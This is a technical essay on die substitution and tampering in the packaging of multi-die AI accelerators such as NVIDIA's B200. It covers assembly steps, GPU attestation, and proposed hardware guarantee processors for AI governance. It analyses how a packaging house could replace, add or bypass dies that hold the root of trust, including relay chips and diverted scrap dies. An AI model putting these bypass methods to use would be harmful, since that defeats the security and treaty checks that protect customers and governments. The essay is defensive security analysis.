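# Die Substitution and Tampering in the Packaging of Multi-Die AI Accelerators

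## How a multi-die accelerator is assembled and how it proves its identity

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known ones are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA designs for data centres. The largest of these now contain several dies in one package. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and the dies sit side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D packaging, and they call a die designed to work with others in the same package a chiplet.

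The packaging house, which may be the foundry that made the processor dies or an outside contractor, handles and assembles all the components. The customer has no easy way to look inside the finished package, so they trust that it contains the dies and wiring the designer specified.

That trust matters more now that accelerators prove their identity cryptographically. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's GPUs can sign a report on their identity and state, and a customer who has checked the report can then release secrets such as the decryption key for an AI model. If the packaging house could swap, add or rewire a die and the signature remained valid, the customer would release those secrets to unvetted hardware. Whether this is possible depends on how the package is assembled and how the signature scheme works.

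### The B200 and the layer underneath it

The NVIDIA B200, a data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation, is a useful example because the chip-analysis firm TechInsights has taken one apart. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a part from a Supermicro server, with two GPU dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the Korean manufacturer SK hynix. In a follow-up, TechInsights (2025) added that each HBM stack has eight memory dies on top of a separate controller (base) die. That makes 2 + 8 × 9 = 74 dies, not counting any silicon in the layer below them.

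The B200 appears to programmers as a single GPU. In the later Blackwell Ultra, which also has two GPU dies, NVIDIA says the dies share a cache and are connected at 10 terabytes per second. The GPU is split into two dies because a lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, called the reticle. Figures in *CoWoS*, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC's description of its packaging, imply roughly 820 square millimetres per reticle. Each GPU die in the B200 is already close to that limit, so adding more silicon requires more dies.

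CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", comes in several versions. In the older CoWoS-S, the dies sit on an interposer, a single large slab of silicon that carries the fine wiring between them. SemiAnalysis notes in *AI Expansion* that this interposer is passive, meaning it contains only metal layers and no transistors, whereas an active one would also hold logic. Metal-filled holes through the interposer carry power and signals down to the bottom of the package. TSMC makes these interposers up to 3.3 reticles in area, about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends its other CoWoS versions for larger ones.

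The B200 uses CoWoS-L, which NVIDIA had not used before. Its interposer is mostly moulded material with relatively coarse copper wiring on both faces, and small silicon bridges are embedded in it only where two dies need a dense connection. Each bridge carries several layers of copper lines less than a micrometre wide. According to the market research firm TrendForce, Intel's rival technology, EMIB, places the bridge in the substrate itself and eliminates the full-size interposer.

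Two details in TSMC's description matter for the security of such a package. The same bridge can be used in several products, so a bridge may be closer to a stock part than to something designed for one customer. The moulded layer can also hold capacitors and other embedded chips, so it is normal to find silicon buried under a GPU die. The number of pieces per package is also rising. According to TrendForce (2026), TSMC plans to produce packages in 2028 with around ten large compute dies and twenty HBM stacks.

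### From wafer to finished package

TSMC makes the GPU dies on a wafer. At wafer test, before the dies are cut apart, a machine presses a card of fine needles onto each die's contacts, runs test patterns, and records in a map which positions passed. SK hynix builds and tests the memory separately and ships each stack as a finished unit, so the packaging house never handles the stack's nine dies individually.

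Testing this early costs money and does not catch everything, but the arithmetic leaves little choice. A package works only if every part works and the assembly goes well, so its yield is the product of the separate yields:

Y = a × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where *a* is the yield of the assembly itself and each *p* is the chance that one part is good. Suppose, to invent a number, that 70% of the GPU dies on a wafer work. Two untested dies would then both work only 49% of the time, and every failed package would take eight good memory stacks to the scrap bin with it. Now suppose that testing raises each of the ten parts (two GPU dies, eight stacks) to 99%. With assembly at the 98% or better that TSMC reports for its current large packages, Y comes to about 0.89. Even then roughly one package in nine would fail, and nobody could practically take it apart to recover the good pieces. Epoch AI, a research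 group that has modelled the cost of the B200, lists final package yield among the things that drive the cost of a CoWoS wafer.

After the test, a saw or laser cuts the wafer apart and a sorting machine picks out the good dies, which then sit loose in trays or on tape for a while. During this time, a die is linked to its history by its recorded position on the wafer and any serial number or key already written into it.

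In the next step, called "chip on wafer", a bonding machine places the GPU dies and memory stacks on interposers that are still part of a larger wafer, and heat melts thousands of tiny solder bumps to connect them. Workers then fill the gaps with a resin called underfill, mould around the dies, and cut the interposer wafer into separate modules. This is the second round of cutting; the first happens before the dies are joined.

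In the "wafer on substrate" step, each module goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that spaces the connections widely enough for a server board. The solder bumps here are larger, and more resin goes in around them. A metal lid then covers the dies and carries heat away.

Testing the finished part takes longer than it used to. TweakTown, summarising research by TrendForce, describes four consecutive procedures for Blackwell: a final test, burn-in, a second final test, and a system-level test. Burn-in runs the part at high temperature and under heavy load to expose early failures. The system-level test runs it much as a server would.

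| Step | Who holds the parts | What they can see | What they can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Foundry or test contractor | Each die's position, contacts and test results | Nearly everything, since no die has met another |
| Dicing and sorting | Foundry or packaging house | Bare dies, front and back | The choice of die; one can take another's place without a mark |
| Chip on wafer | Packaging house | All the dies, the interposer and the pads where they meet | Solder joints, until the resin sets; after that, removal usually ruins something |
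| Wafer on substrate | The same company or a second one | The module from outside, and the substrate | The module's place on the substrate, until the resin sets |
| Lid | Usually whoever did the substrate step | The backs of the dies, for the last time | The lid, though removal tends to leave traces |
| Final test and burn-in | Packaging house or test contractor | Electrical behaviour at the outer contacts | Nothing inside the package; some fuses and firmware may still be open to change |

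The last column describes ordinary factory rework. A well-funded laboratory could do somewhat better, but only on a few packages a week and with considerable breakage. Substitution is easiest between dicing and bonding, when it would require only placing a different die in the tray, so it is important to count the dies entering and leaving the building. By final test, substitution is difficult, but the tester measures only signals at the package's contacts, so a substitute that behaved correctly there would look like a good part.

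### Who does the work

People use "CoWoS" for both the chip-on-wafer and wafer-on-substrate steps, but different companies often carry them out. For years TSMC kept the chip-on-wafer step, which TrendForce notes is harder and more profitable, and handed much of the wafer-on-substrate step to contractors known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The relevant ones here are ASE of Taiwan, its sister company SPIL, and Amkor of the United States.

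That division is now loosening. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) relays a Korean press report from August that TSMC has decided to outsource far more of the die-mounting step too, after previously outsourcing only limited volumes. The reason is a capacity shortage. TSMC's monthly capacity was on course to rise from about 70,000 wafers in 2025 to between 130,000 and 140,000 by the end of 2026, but demand would still exceed supply by around 20%. The article also describes a second arrangement, reportedly promoted by large chipmakers rather than TSMC, in which TSMC would make the wafers and ship them directly to ASE or SPIL for all the remaining steps. One contractor would then hold the loose dies, the interposers and the finished packages, and TSMC would no longer be part of the chain of custody after the wafer stage.

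Even so, the contractor would not make every part. SemiAnalysis notes that firms like ASE and Amkor must buy their silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry such as UMC. An additional company therefore makes some of the package's wiring and ships it to the contractor.

TSMC still dominates packaging at the top end of the market. DIGITIMES, in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), estimates that manufacturers will ship 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators in 2027 and that 85.8% of them will use TSMC packaging. That leaves about 3.7 million units, which is still a large number. "TSMC packaging" here means TSMC's process, and given how much TSMC subcontracts, some of those accelerators will be partly assembled at another company's site.

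Suppliers other than TSMC have a larger share of packaging capacity than of accelerators. *Tech Forum 2025* reports an earlier DIGITIMES forecast that they will hold 31% of the world's CoWoS-class capacity by the end of 2026, up from 26% two years before. Server processors probably explain part of the gap between that 31% and the 14.2% share of accelerators. *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that TSMC's lines are full and that it gives accelerator customers priority, which pushes server CPU orders towards ASE, SPIL and Amkor. It also reports that ASE and SPIL's combined capacity for this kind of packaging will pass Amkor's for the first time in 2027. Lines built for server processors could later take accelerators, though, and Taiwan's packaging and test contractors have money to build them, with US$14.6 billion of planned investment according to *AI packaging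 race heats up* (Wang, 2026).

Amkor is expanding in Arizona, where TSMC already makes Blackwell wafers. TweakTown's *NVIDIA to send Arizona Blackwell chips back to Taiwan for final assembly* explains that those wafers had to cross the Pacific for CoWoS packaging because no American plant could do it. In June 2026 the two companies signed a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy advanced packaging and test services from Amkor in the state, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Amkor is building the plant in Peoria and plans to start production in 2028, according to a forum post, SemiWiki's *TSMC breaks cover with a 10-year Amkor packaging deal*, which lists CoWoS among the technologies the two may use. An earlier TSMC release on the partnership described "turnkey" packaging and test, meaning that Amkor would take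 in wafers and return finished, tested parts. This would eliminate the ocean crossing, but a single contractor would have custody during nearly all the steps in the table above.

### Keys, certificates and attestation

None of these companies' records come with the package in a form the customer can check, but the package does carry a secret number.

A private key makes digital signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them but cannot make new ones. A device key is a private key that exists only inside one device, so a valid signature shows that this device took part. However, nothing in the public key itself links it to a genuine GPU. A certificate provides that link by binding the public key to a named owner in a short document signed by an authority. The authority's own key usually has a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root that the checking party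 already trusts.

All this depends on the root of trust, a small circuit that holds the device's secret and starts the boot process, in which each piece of code verifies the next before letting it run. Nothing else in the system checks this circuit. It can be inside or outside the processor. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists internal roots of trust, external ones, and separate security chips known as TPMs for different components of the network switches in GB200 racks.

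NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how this works in its GPUs. The fullest public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the H100's scheme by intercepting traffic between the driver software and the hardware and comparing it with patents. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, one before the B200, and has a single GPU die. Its Device Identity Key is burned into fuses, microscopic links that can change state only once. According to the paper, only SEC2, a small security processor on the die, can read the key. For Blackwell, NVIDIA confirms that each GPU gets a private signing key at manufacture and that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer.

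In attestation, a device uses such a key to show a remote party what it is and what it is running. On the H100, the process works roughly as follows.

1. At boot, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. A measurement here is a cryptographic hash, a short digest that changes if the firmware changes. The identity key then signs a certificate for the new public key.
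2. The verifier, a program acting for the customer, collects a chain of five certificates. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU. The provisioner, model and root certificates come from the driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver.
3. It checks each signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
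4. It requests a report. The GPU returns up to 64 measurements under the attestation key's signature.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with a signed list of expected values that NVIDIA publishes. Any mismatch means failure.

One more ingredient stops an attacker from recording a good report and replaying it later. The verifier includes a random number in its request, a nonce, and, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the same GPU, the signed report has to contain it. In symbols the signature is

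σ = Sign(AK_private, measurements ‖ nonce)

where AK is the attestation key and ‖ means "joined to". An old report carries an old nonce and fails.

This is a sound way to establish that a particular key is present and that the firmware is what NVIDIA shipped, but it was not designed to guard against the packaging house. Gu and colleagues mention measurements of firmware and configuration, but not of which memory stacks or bridges surround the key. The H100 has only one GPU die, so that die must be the one that signs. The B200 has two, and NVIDIA refers to "a private signing key" for the GPU as a whole without naming the die that holds it. The signature from whichever die holds the key, the signing die, stands for 74 pieces of silicon but can directly authenticate only the signing die itself. A dishonest assembler could therefore replace that die, add something next to it, or leave it alone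 and work around it.

The threat model has the same gap. Gu and colleagues treat attacks that open the package and probe its internal wiring or memory as out of scope for NVIDIA's scheme, arguing that dense layers of packaging make such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. That argument is fair for an attacker who buys a finished GPU, but it doesn't apply to the company that assembles the package, which handles the dies before those layers are added.

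NVIDIA says the fuses are blown at "the time of manufacturing", and Gu and colleagues write of "silicon manufacturing", which could mean wafer test or a later step. If it happens at wafer test, each die reaches the packaging house with its identity already fixed, and a blank or foreign die will lack a valid certificate. If it happens at final test, the company that assembled the package may also be running the equipment that writes its identity. NVIDIA does put certifying authorities on factory floors for at least one other product, the TPM in its switch trays. According to its documentation, the authority that certifies each TPM has separate instances for different manufacturing facilities. The GPU arrangement may be quite different.

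A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is another way to give a die a secret, without writing one in. A common type uses ordinary memory cells, each of which settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The value each cell tends toward depends on tiny manufacturing variations that no factory can reproduce on purpose, so a few thousand cells together form a fingerprint of the die. Some cells change value between readings, so the circuit uses error correction to derive the same key every time. No stored key can be found on the die when the power is off.

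A PUF still needs enrolment, in which somebody reads the fingerprint, or the public key derived from it, and records it as genuine for later comparison. Whoever does this decides which dies count as genuine, and a substitute die enrolled by mistake would pass every later check. Like a fused key, a PUF in a GPU die identifies only that die. It can show that the die is the one somebody enrolled, but it provides no information about the memory stack soldered a millimetre away.

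## Replacing, adding or bypassing the die that holds the root of trust

A dishonest packaging house could attack the root of trust by replacing the die that holds it, adding another die that interferes with its signals, or leaving the genuine die in place and building the package so that everything else runs without it. Replacement usually fails because the new die has no key that a verifier will accept. Bypassing the genuine die is more worrying because that die can still produce signatures the verifier accepts. How practical these attacks are depends on whether the designer put the root of trust inside a large compute die, in a small die of its own, or on the circuit board outside the package.

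### Where NVIDIA puts it

NVIDIA puts one root of trust inside the GPU and often a second on the board. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the internal root of trust is a small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP boots from read-only memory inside the GPU as soon as it gets power, before the host computer loads a driver. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, which checks and loads the software for the GPU System Processor (GSP), the processor that manages the rest of the GPU.

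The external root of trust is a separate chip, which Gu and colleagues identify as the CEC1736, a Microchip controller. An NVIDIA engineer described the boot order on the company's developer forum, in reply to the question *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The external chip starts first and checks the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's own boot code then checks again. The engineer gave two reasons for having the extra chip. It controls updates to the flash memory that stores the firmware, so it makes sense for it to check the contents too, and it can report on itself and the flash through a channel separate from the host.

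The engineer wrote "if present", so some boards may lack this chip, but NVIDIA still ships external roots of trust. Its release notes for the GB300, a rack-scale Blackwell Ultra system, list firmware for them. NVIDIA lists five external roots of trust in the GB200 switch tray, each of which signs measurements of a neighbouring chip's firmware.

Much is undocumented, and NVIDIA's own accounts differ on which processor on the GPU handles attestation. Gu and colleagues found that a conference talk assigned it to the FSP while the company's patents assigned it to SEC2, and the engineer on the forum described software on the GSP signing the messages. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice between the FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. On the H100, which processor handles attestation also makes no difference to an attack by a packaging house,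 because all three are on one die.

NVIDIA's public documents do not specify which of the B200's two dies signs, whether the other die has its own working security processor, or whether either die checks the other's identity before they share data. Anyone assessing the B200's security against a dishonest assembler would have to get those answers from NVIDIA.

None of these documents describes a separate security die inside the package. For AI accelerators, such a die is mostly a proposal, though people working on AI governance take it seriously.

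### What attestation would catch

Suppose the packaging house mounts a look-alike die with no enrolled key. The look-alike can generate a key pair of its own and sign a perfectly well-formed report. The verifier's decision, simplified from the steps in the previous section, is

accept = C ∧ R ∧ S ∧ M

where ∧ means "and", and the four conditions are a certificate chain that ends at the trusted root (C), no revocations (R), a valid signature on a fresh report (S) and matching measurements (M). The look-alike fails C, because no NVIDIA authority ever signed a certificate for its public key. It could present a genuine die's certificate, which isn't secret, but then it would fail S for lack of the matching private key. Nor could the attacker set up a certificate authority of its own. For its external roots of trust, NVIDIA supports only certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root.

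A substitute die needs either a stolen key or help from somebody who controls enrolment. Extracting a fused key from a genuine die would take a well-equipped laboratory. Every copy would have the same identity, so an operator who noticed that identity in two data centres could ask NVIDIA to revoke it. Help with enrolment would let the attacker avoid both problems.

The substitute could also be a genuine die that was supposed to be scrapped. If NVIDIA enrolled the die at wafer test and somebody later wrote it off as defective, its key would still work unless NVIDIA also revoked the certificate. The packaging house would then have an accelerator that nobody had counted. Maarten Bron of the security laboratory Riscure, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Security Risks Widen With Commercial Chiplets*, suggests that 20% more chips may end up in use through the grey market. He also suggests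 that requiring the maker to activate each part would make the surplus useless. Activation would help here only if the maker did it after packaging and kept an accurate count.

Bypassing the genuine die is a different problem, because C, R, S and M are all about the key and the firmware, and none depends on what the die controls. All four could be true even if the package's genuine, powered, correctly booted security die no longer governed the computing. Software can partly address this kind of problem, since a computer can hash a program immediately before running it. Bunnie Huang (2019), in *Supply Chain Security Talk*, points out that hardware has no equivalent, because "hashing" a chip would mean taking it apart and inspecting every transistor and wire, which would probably destroy it. The customer therefore relies on an earlier check, and the part may have changed since.

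### Bank cards with a second chip

Criminals have already exploited this gap between a genuine signature and a genuine device. In 2011, about 40 forged payment cards were found, each containing two chips. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues examined one for a French court and believed it was the most sophisticated smart-card fraud found until then (*When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, 2015). The forgers had cut one chip from a genuine stolen card and wired a second chip to it, so that the second chip sat between the first and the shop's payment terminal. They fitted both into the plastic body of another stolen card.

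For most commands, the second chip passed messages in both directions, and the genuine chip answered as usual. But in slides on the case, Ferradi uses measurements of the card's power consumption to show that the second chip replied to the PIN check without forwarding it, so a thief didn't need to know the PIN. Other researchers had demonstrated the weakness the year before with a bulky programmable circuit board, and had warned that shrinking the board was mostly a mechanical problem.

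The fraud brought in less than €600,000 over 7,000 transactions, or at most €15,000 per card, which was enough to make the engineering worthwhile. French bankers first became suspicious when they noticed that cards stolen in France were being used in Belgium. Once investigators had a card, they found that heat had deformed the back, that there were traces of glue, and that the card was 0.4 to 0.7 millimetres too thick. An X-ray showed the extra wires, and the account number the chip reported differed from the one embossed on the plastic. The forensic work took three months full-time.

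The logic of this attack applies very well to accelerators. A genuine chip produced valid cryptographic output, and the forgers changed one message that the cryptography didn't protect. The engineering transfers less well because one cheap chip can relay everything on a bank card, which has a handful of contacts and a slow connection. The link between a Blackwell GPU's two dies is far too fast, and has far too many joints, for a small chip to relay its signals.

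Control connections, however, such as the line that releases a processor from reset or the bus that carries firmware from flash, have few wires and run slowly, much like the card's. The forgery is therefore a fair model for attacks on a root of trust that sends its decisions to another chip, but a poor one for attacks on a root of trust inside the GPU die. Unlike the card forgers, the packaging house would build the altered part from scratch on its normal equipment, leaving no melted plastic or old glue to find.

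### How the placement changes the attack

When the root of trust is inside the compute die, replacing it means replacing the compute die, the most expensive and complicated silicon in the package. An extra die placed nearby could reach only the signals that leave the compute die, which include its traffic with memory but not the signals between the FSP and the processors it starts.

Bypassing the die is even less attractive. The attacker would have to obtain another processor to do the GPU's work, and use up a genuine GPU die to produce the signatures that disguise it. This would make sense only if the hidden processor did something the genuine one wouldn't, such as copying a customer's model. The B200 complicates this because its second GPU die already does half the work, and NVIDIA hasn't published how firmly the signing die controls that second die.

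A small security die is easier to attack. It could probably use an older manufacturing process, so a fake would cost less to make, although it would still fail attestation without an enrolled key. The greater weakness is the connection between the two dies, which must carry the security die's approval of the firmware or workload to the compute die. If this approval is a plain electrical signal, any part that produces the same signal can imitate it, while the genuine security die keeps signing reports that can no longer be trusted. If the compute die instead requires a cryptographic response that only the enrolled security die can produce, a packaging house can't imitate the approval. It could still try to relay genuine responses, which the section on certificates and challenges between dies covers.

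When the root of trust is a separate chip on the board, the packaging house never handles it, but the board assembler could tamper with it. This split is an advantage because neither company alone can alter both the package and the external chip. However, tampering is easier at the board level, because the controller is a commercial part and the wires around it are far larger than anything inside a package. In NVIDIA's arrangement, the FSP limits what such an attacker would gain. Even if altered firmware got past the external chip, the FSP would not run it without a valid NVIDIA signature.

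Swapping a loose die on the production line takes seconds, but an added die needs space, power and wiring. An attacker would therefore have to prepare a modified interposer or bridge well in advance, and would probably have to deceive its maker or secure the maker's cooperation.

| Root of trust | Act | What it needs | What it would gain | Ordinary test most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
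| Inside the compute die | Substitute | A working full-size die that fits, and an enrolled key | Control of everything that die does | Attestation; speed and power at final test |
| | Add | Room and wiring beside the die; knowledge of its outside signals | Access to traffic leaving the die | X-ray; comparison of power draw with a known good part |
| | Bypass | A second processor able to do the GPU's work | Unvetted computing under a genuine identity | System-level test, through speed and heat |
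| In its own small die | Substitute | A compatible small die and an enrolled key | Control over what the compute die may run | Attestation |
| | Add | A relay die, altered wiring and knowledge of the interface | Forged approvals alongside valid signatures | X-ray; attestation would probably pass |
| | Bypass | A compute die that accepts approval without cryptographic proof | Full use of the compute die without its safeguards | A test that withholds approval and checks that the compute die stops |
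| On the board | Substitute | A compatible controller, an enrolled key and access to board assembly | Control of firmware updates and board-level reports | Attestation of the external chip |
| | Add | Access to a few slow connections on the board | A chance to alter firmware on its way to the GPU | Board inspection; the GPU's own signature check |
| | Bypass | A second source of firmware that the GPU will read | Use of signed firmware that the external chip did not approve | Comparison of the external chip's report with the GPU's own |

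The test for a bypassed security die will probably get less attention than it deserves. Factory tests are designed to find parts that don't work, so a part that keeps working after its security die has refused permission will pass them. A designer can cheaply add a test for this, but an honest party has to run it, and the packaging house may also run final test. The test might also miss a bypass that stays dormant until the part reaches the customer.

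Attestation only helps customers who use it, and NVIDIA's threat model has the gap described in the previous section. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks", such as recording traffic on the connection to the host, among the threats the design addresses, but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Its assurance that hardware vendors provide ways to detect meaningful modification covers shipping but not assembly.

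### The guarantee processor

A bypassed root of trust could mean stolen data for a company renting GPUs or, in AI governance, an agreement between countries that no longer constrains one of them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware, called flexHEG, that would let an AI developer prove facts about its computing, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing its models.

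The proposal's two main components are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure that protects it from physical tampering. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, checks its activity against the agreed rules and signs the result. In some versions it can also block work that breaks the rules. It is a root of trust with much wider functions than usual, and those with a motive to defeat it may include the government of the country where the accelerators are.

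Petrie and Aarne consider putting the guarantee processor in the main die, a separate chiplet, the memory, the network card or a plug-in device. They favour the main die for security, because signals that stay inside a chip are much harder to modify. They also note that putting the guarantee processor on the same mask as the accelerator makes diversion harder. A mask is the master pattern from which the foundry prints a die, so every accelerator die is made with a guarantee processor in it. If the guarantee processor is a separate chiplet, the packaging house receives accelerator dies without one and could package some of them that way. Such a package would fail any check that required a guarantee certificate, but nobody would run that check in a secret data centre.

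Building the guarantee processor into the main die would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to get the change into all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older accelerators stop being useful for frontier work. The total is roughly four to eight years, but they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They therefore look closely at add-on hardware, particularly replacing the network card, which a third party might manage without the accelerator maker's help. This keeps the guarantee processor away from the packaging house, but they acknowledge that it also makes the processor easier to separate from the accelerator and requires extra supply-chain security.

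Their more robust design is the interlock, which places the guarantee processor on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The processor could then monitor everything that enters, even if the accelerator were untrustworthy. If the interlock is a chiplet, however, the packaging house builds that path, and the guarantee holds only if there is no second path. The interlock would also have to keep up with the traffic. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second to memory, 0.9 to neighbouring GPUs and 0.128 over the connection to the wider network. An interlock closer to the compute die can monitor more of this traffic but has to be faster.

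Encryption would limit what an attacker could do with a bypass. In the same proposal, guarantee processors control the keys that accelerators use to communicate with each other. An accelerator with a hidden second path could still compute alone, but without its guarantee processor it couldn't decrypt traffic from unaltered machines, so an attacker would need a whole cluster of altered accelerators to train a large model secretly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic between GPUs would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all the memory traffic about 11%.

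The number of packages an attacker must alter depends on the goal. Stealing a model's weights might take one compromised device, while escaping a licence requirement might take thousands or millions. Altering that many on a packaging line would be much harder to hide than altering one.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list compromise of the manufacturing process among the threats an international body would have to guard against, and they call for oversight of production. They also suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the accelerator would lock up if the processors' outputs disagreed. This might raise the overhead from 5% of the cost to 10%. The scheme protects against a backdoor in either processor. It offers much less protection against the packaging house, which would mount both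 processors and the circuit that compares their outputs, and would only have to defeat the comparison. Aarne and Petrie recognise that this circuit needs an enclosure that both sides trust.

The enclosure is similarly limited because it is meant to stop people from opening a finished device, and an assembler works before the enclosure is closed. Sealing an already altered package would protect the alteration from inspection.

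### The case against worrying

Sceptics have good arguments, most obviously that one company usually controls the whole design. *Semiconductor Engineering* says chiplet authenticity has been "largely a non-issue" until now because the companies it lists as using chiplets (AMD, Intel and Marvell) sourced them internally. NVIDIA is in much the same position. It buys the B200's memory from SK hynix but designs both GPU dies itself. There is no open market where a fake die could be sold and then mounted by mistake.

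The interfaces are also proprietary. A substitute would have to match the position of every joint, the voltages and timing, and a protocol that NVIDIA doesn't publish. It would need its own masks and fabrication run, and very few foundries have a process suitable for a GPU die. Many engineers would have to know about the project or be misled. NVIDIA has the complete layout of its own dies and could compare a suspicious one against it. *ToSHI*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, describes how much worse off a company is when it buys chiplets from others, since it has neither their layouts nor their test patterns.

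A sensible attacker would look for a cheaper method, and the record suggests that real attackers do. Schneier (2019), in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust*, recalls that the US National Security Agency tampered with Cisco routers on their way to the Syrian telephone company, which required no access to a chip factory. Huang describes hardware attacks that cost a penny and take a few seconds. The counterfeits that distributors find are mostly a commercial nuisance, such as old chips pulled from discarded products and sold as new, although *Semiconductor Engineering* reports that some carry authentication codes that match the manufacturer's.

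The best-known report of a deliberately added chip, published by Bloomberg in 2018, remains unproven. It said that Chinese spies had put tiny chips into computer products made in China. Apple, Amazon and others denied it, as Schneier noted in *Chinese Supply Chain Hardware Attack*. *Modchips of the State*, a later talk, examined whether such an implant was technically feasible, but said that nobody outside Bloomberg knew whether the story was true. There is no publicly documented case of a swapped or added die in an AI accelerator's package.

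These arguments are convincing about a forged GPU die, but they don't cover everything else a packaging house could do. A genuine die diverted from the scrap bin needs no fabrication run, and a relay chip on a few control lines doesn't have to reproduce the GPU. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) reports Huang's estimates that hiding an implant inside a chip's package would cost tens of thousands of dollars if fine wires connect it, and hundreds of thousands if the package is barely larger than the chip itself. Those figures are for much simpler parts than a B200, where the cost would surely be higher, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a new GPU die and well within a government's means.

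Keeping the interfaces secret also protects less against TSMC than against an outside packaging contractor, which may know only where the joints go. TSMC makes the GPU dies as well as packaging them, so it already has their layouts, though working out a protocol from a layout would be a large job. TSMC also has far more to lose than a contractor if anyone discovered it tampering.

The lack of published attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have mostly studied other adversaries. In *Securing Heterogeneous 2.5D ICs Against IP Theft through Dynamic Interposer Obfuscation*, Talukdar, Chaudhuri and colleagues observed in 2023 that recent security work on 2.5D packages had considered only rogue chiplets. Their threat model adds a dishonest interposer maker and a dishonest end user. They list packaging among the sources of distrust but divide manufacturers into chiplet makers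 and interposer makers, with no separate category for the company that joins the chiplets to the interposer.

The single-designer argument will also weaken if buying chiplets becomes common. Industry insiders told *Semiconductor Engineering* to expect complex designs with 100 or more chiplets, many from different vendors and some handling secure boot. UCIe, a shared standard for connecting chiplets, would give an attacker the published interface that is missing today. Vashistha and colleagues found that the first version of UCIe left security policy to the package designer.

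A guarantee processor in its own chiplet would bring several of these changes at once. Governments that distrust the accelerator's maker would want another company to design it, and Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open so that anyone can audit it. The processor would be a small, publicly documented die from a second company, mounted beside a GPU that can work without it. Openness is a good way to establish that the processor has no backdoor, but an open design from a second company lacks the obscurity and single designer that the sceptics rely on. The remaining protection would be the enrolled key and a compute die that will not run without cryptographic proof that the key is present. Only the accelerator's maker can build that requirement into the compute die.

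## Replacing memory stacks and altering the interposer wiring

Most of the dies in an accelerator are memory. In the B200, 72 of the 74 dies belong to the eight HBM stacks, and a key enrolled in a GPU die does not authenticate them. They also lack the secrecy that helps protect a GPU die, because JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, publishes the HBM interface so that stacks from different makers are interchangeable. A packaging house could therefore buy a substitute that fits. Altering the wiring between the dies is harder than replacing a stack, because the memory links run so fast that a small change can stop them working.

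### What is in a stack

The memory dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The stack's speed comes mainly from having a very large number of data lines. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), an early version of the standard, divides a stack into as many as eight channels. Each channel has its own commands, 128 data lines and a portion of the memory that no other channel can reach. The bandwidth of the whole stack is

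B = w × r / 8

where *w* is the number of data lines, *r* is the number of bits per second on each line, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. HBM3, which JEDEC published in 2022, has 16 channels and runs at up to 6.4 gigabits per second per line. With 1,024 lines, that comes to 819 gigabytes per second. According to JEDEC's announcement on Business Wire, HBM4 has 32 channels and 2,048 lines at up to 8 gigabits per second, or about 2 terabytes per second in total.

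All of this data passes through the base die on its way between the processor and the DRAM. The 2015 standard made the base die optional and let each manufacturer decide what to put in it. The American memory maker Micron describes the base die in its HBM2E stacks as a layer that connects to the processor and adds other functions to the memory. Stacks arrive at the packaging house finished, so swapping a whole stack would be fairly easy. But the packaging house would need a memory maker's help or its own stacking line to change the base die inside a stack.

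HBM4 makes the base die a more capable part. Memory makers used to produce it with their DRAM process, but TrendForce reports that from HBM4 onwards it is made with a foundry's logic process, the kind used for processors. Samsung uses its own 4-nanometre process and SK hynix uses a 12-nanometre one from TSMC. In a later article, TrendForce expects TSMC to also make Micron's base dies for HBM4E, the next version. The wider interface forced the change because routing that many connections in a base die made with a DRAM process was close to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4*.

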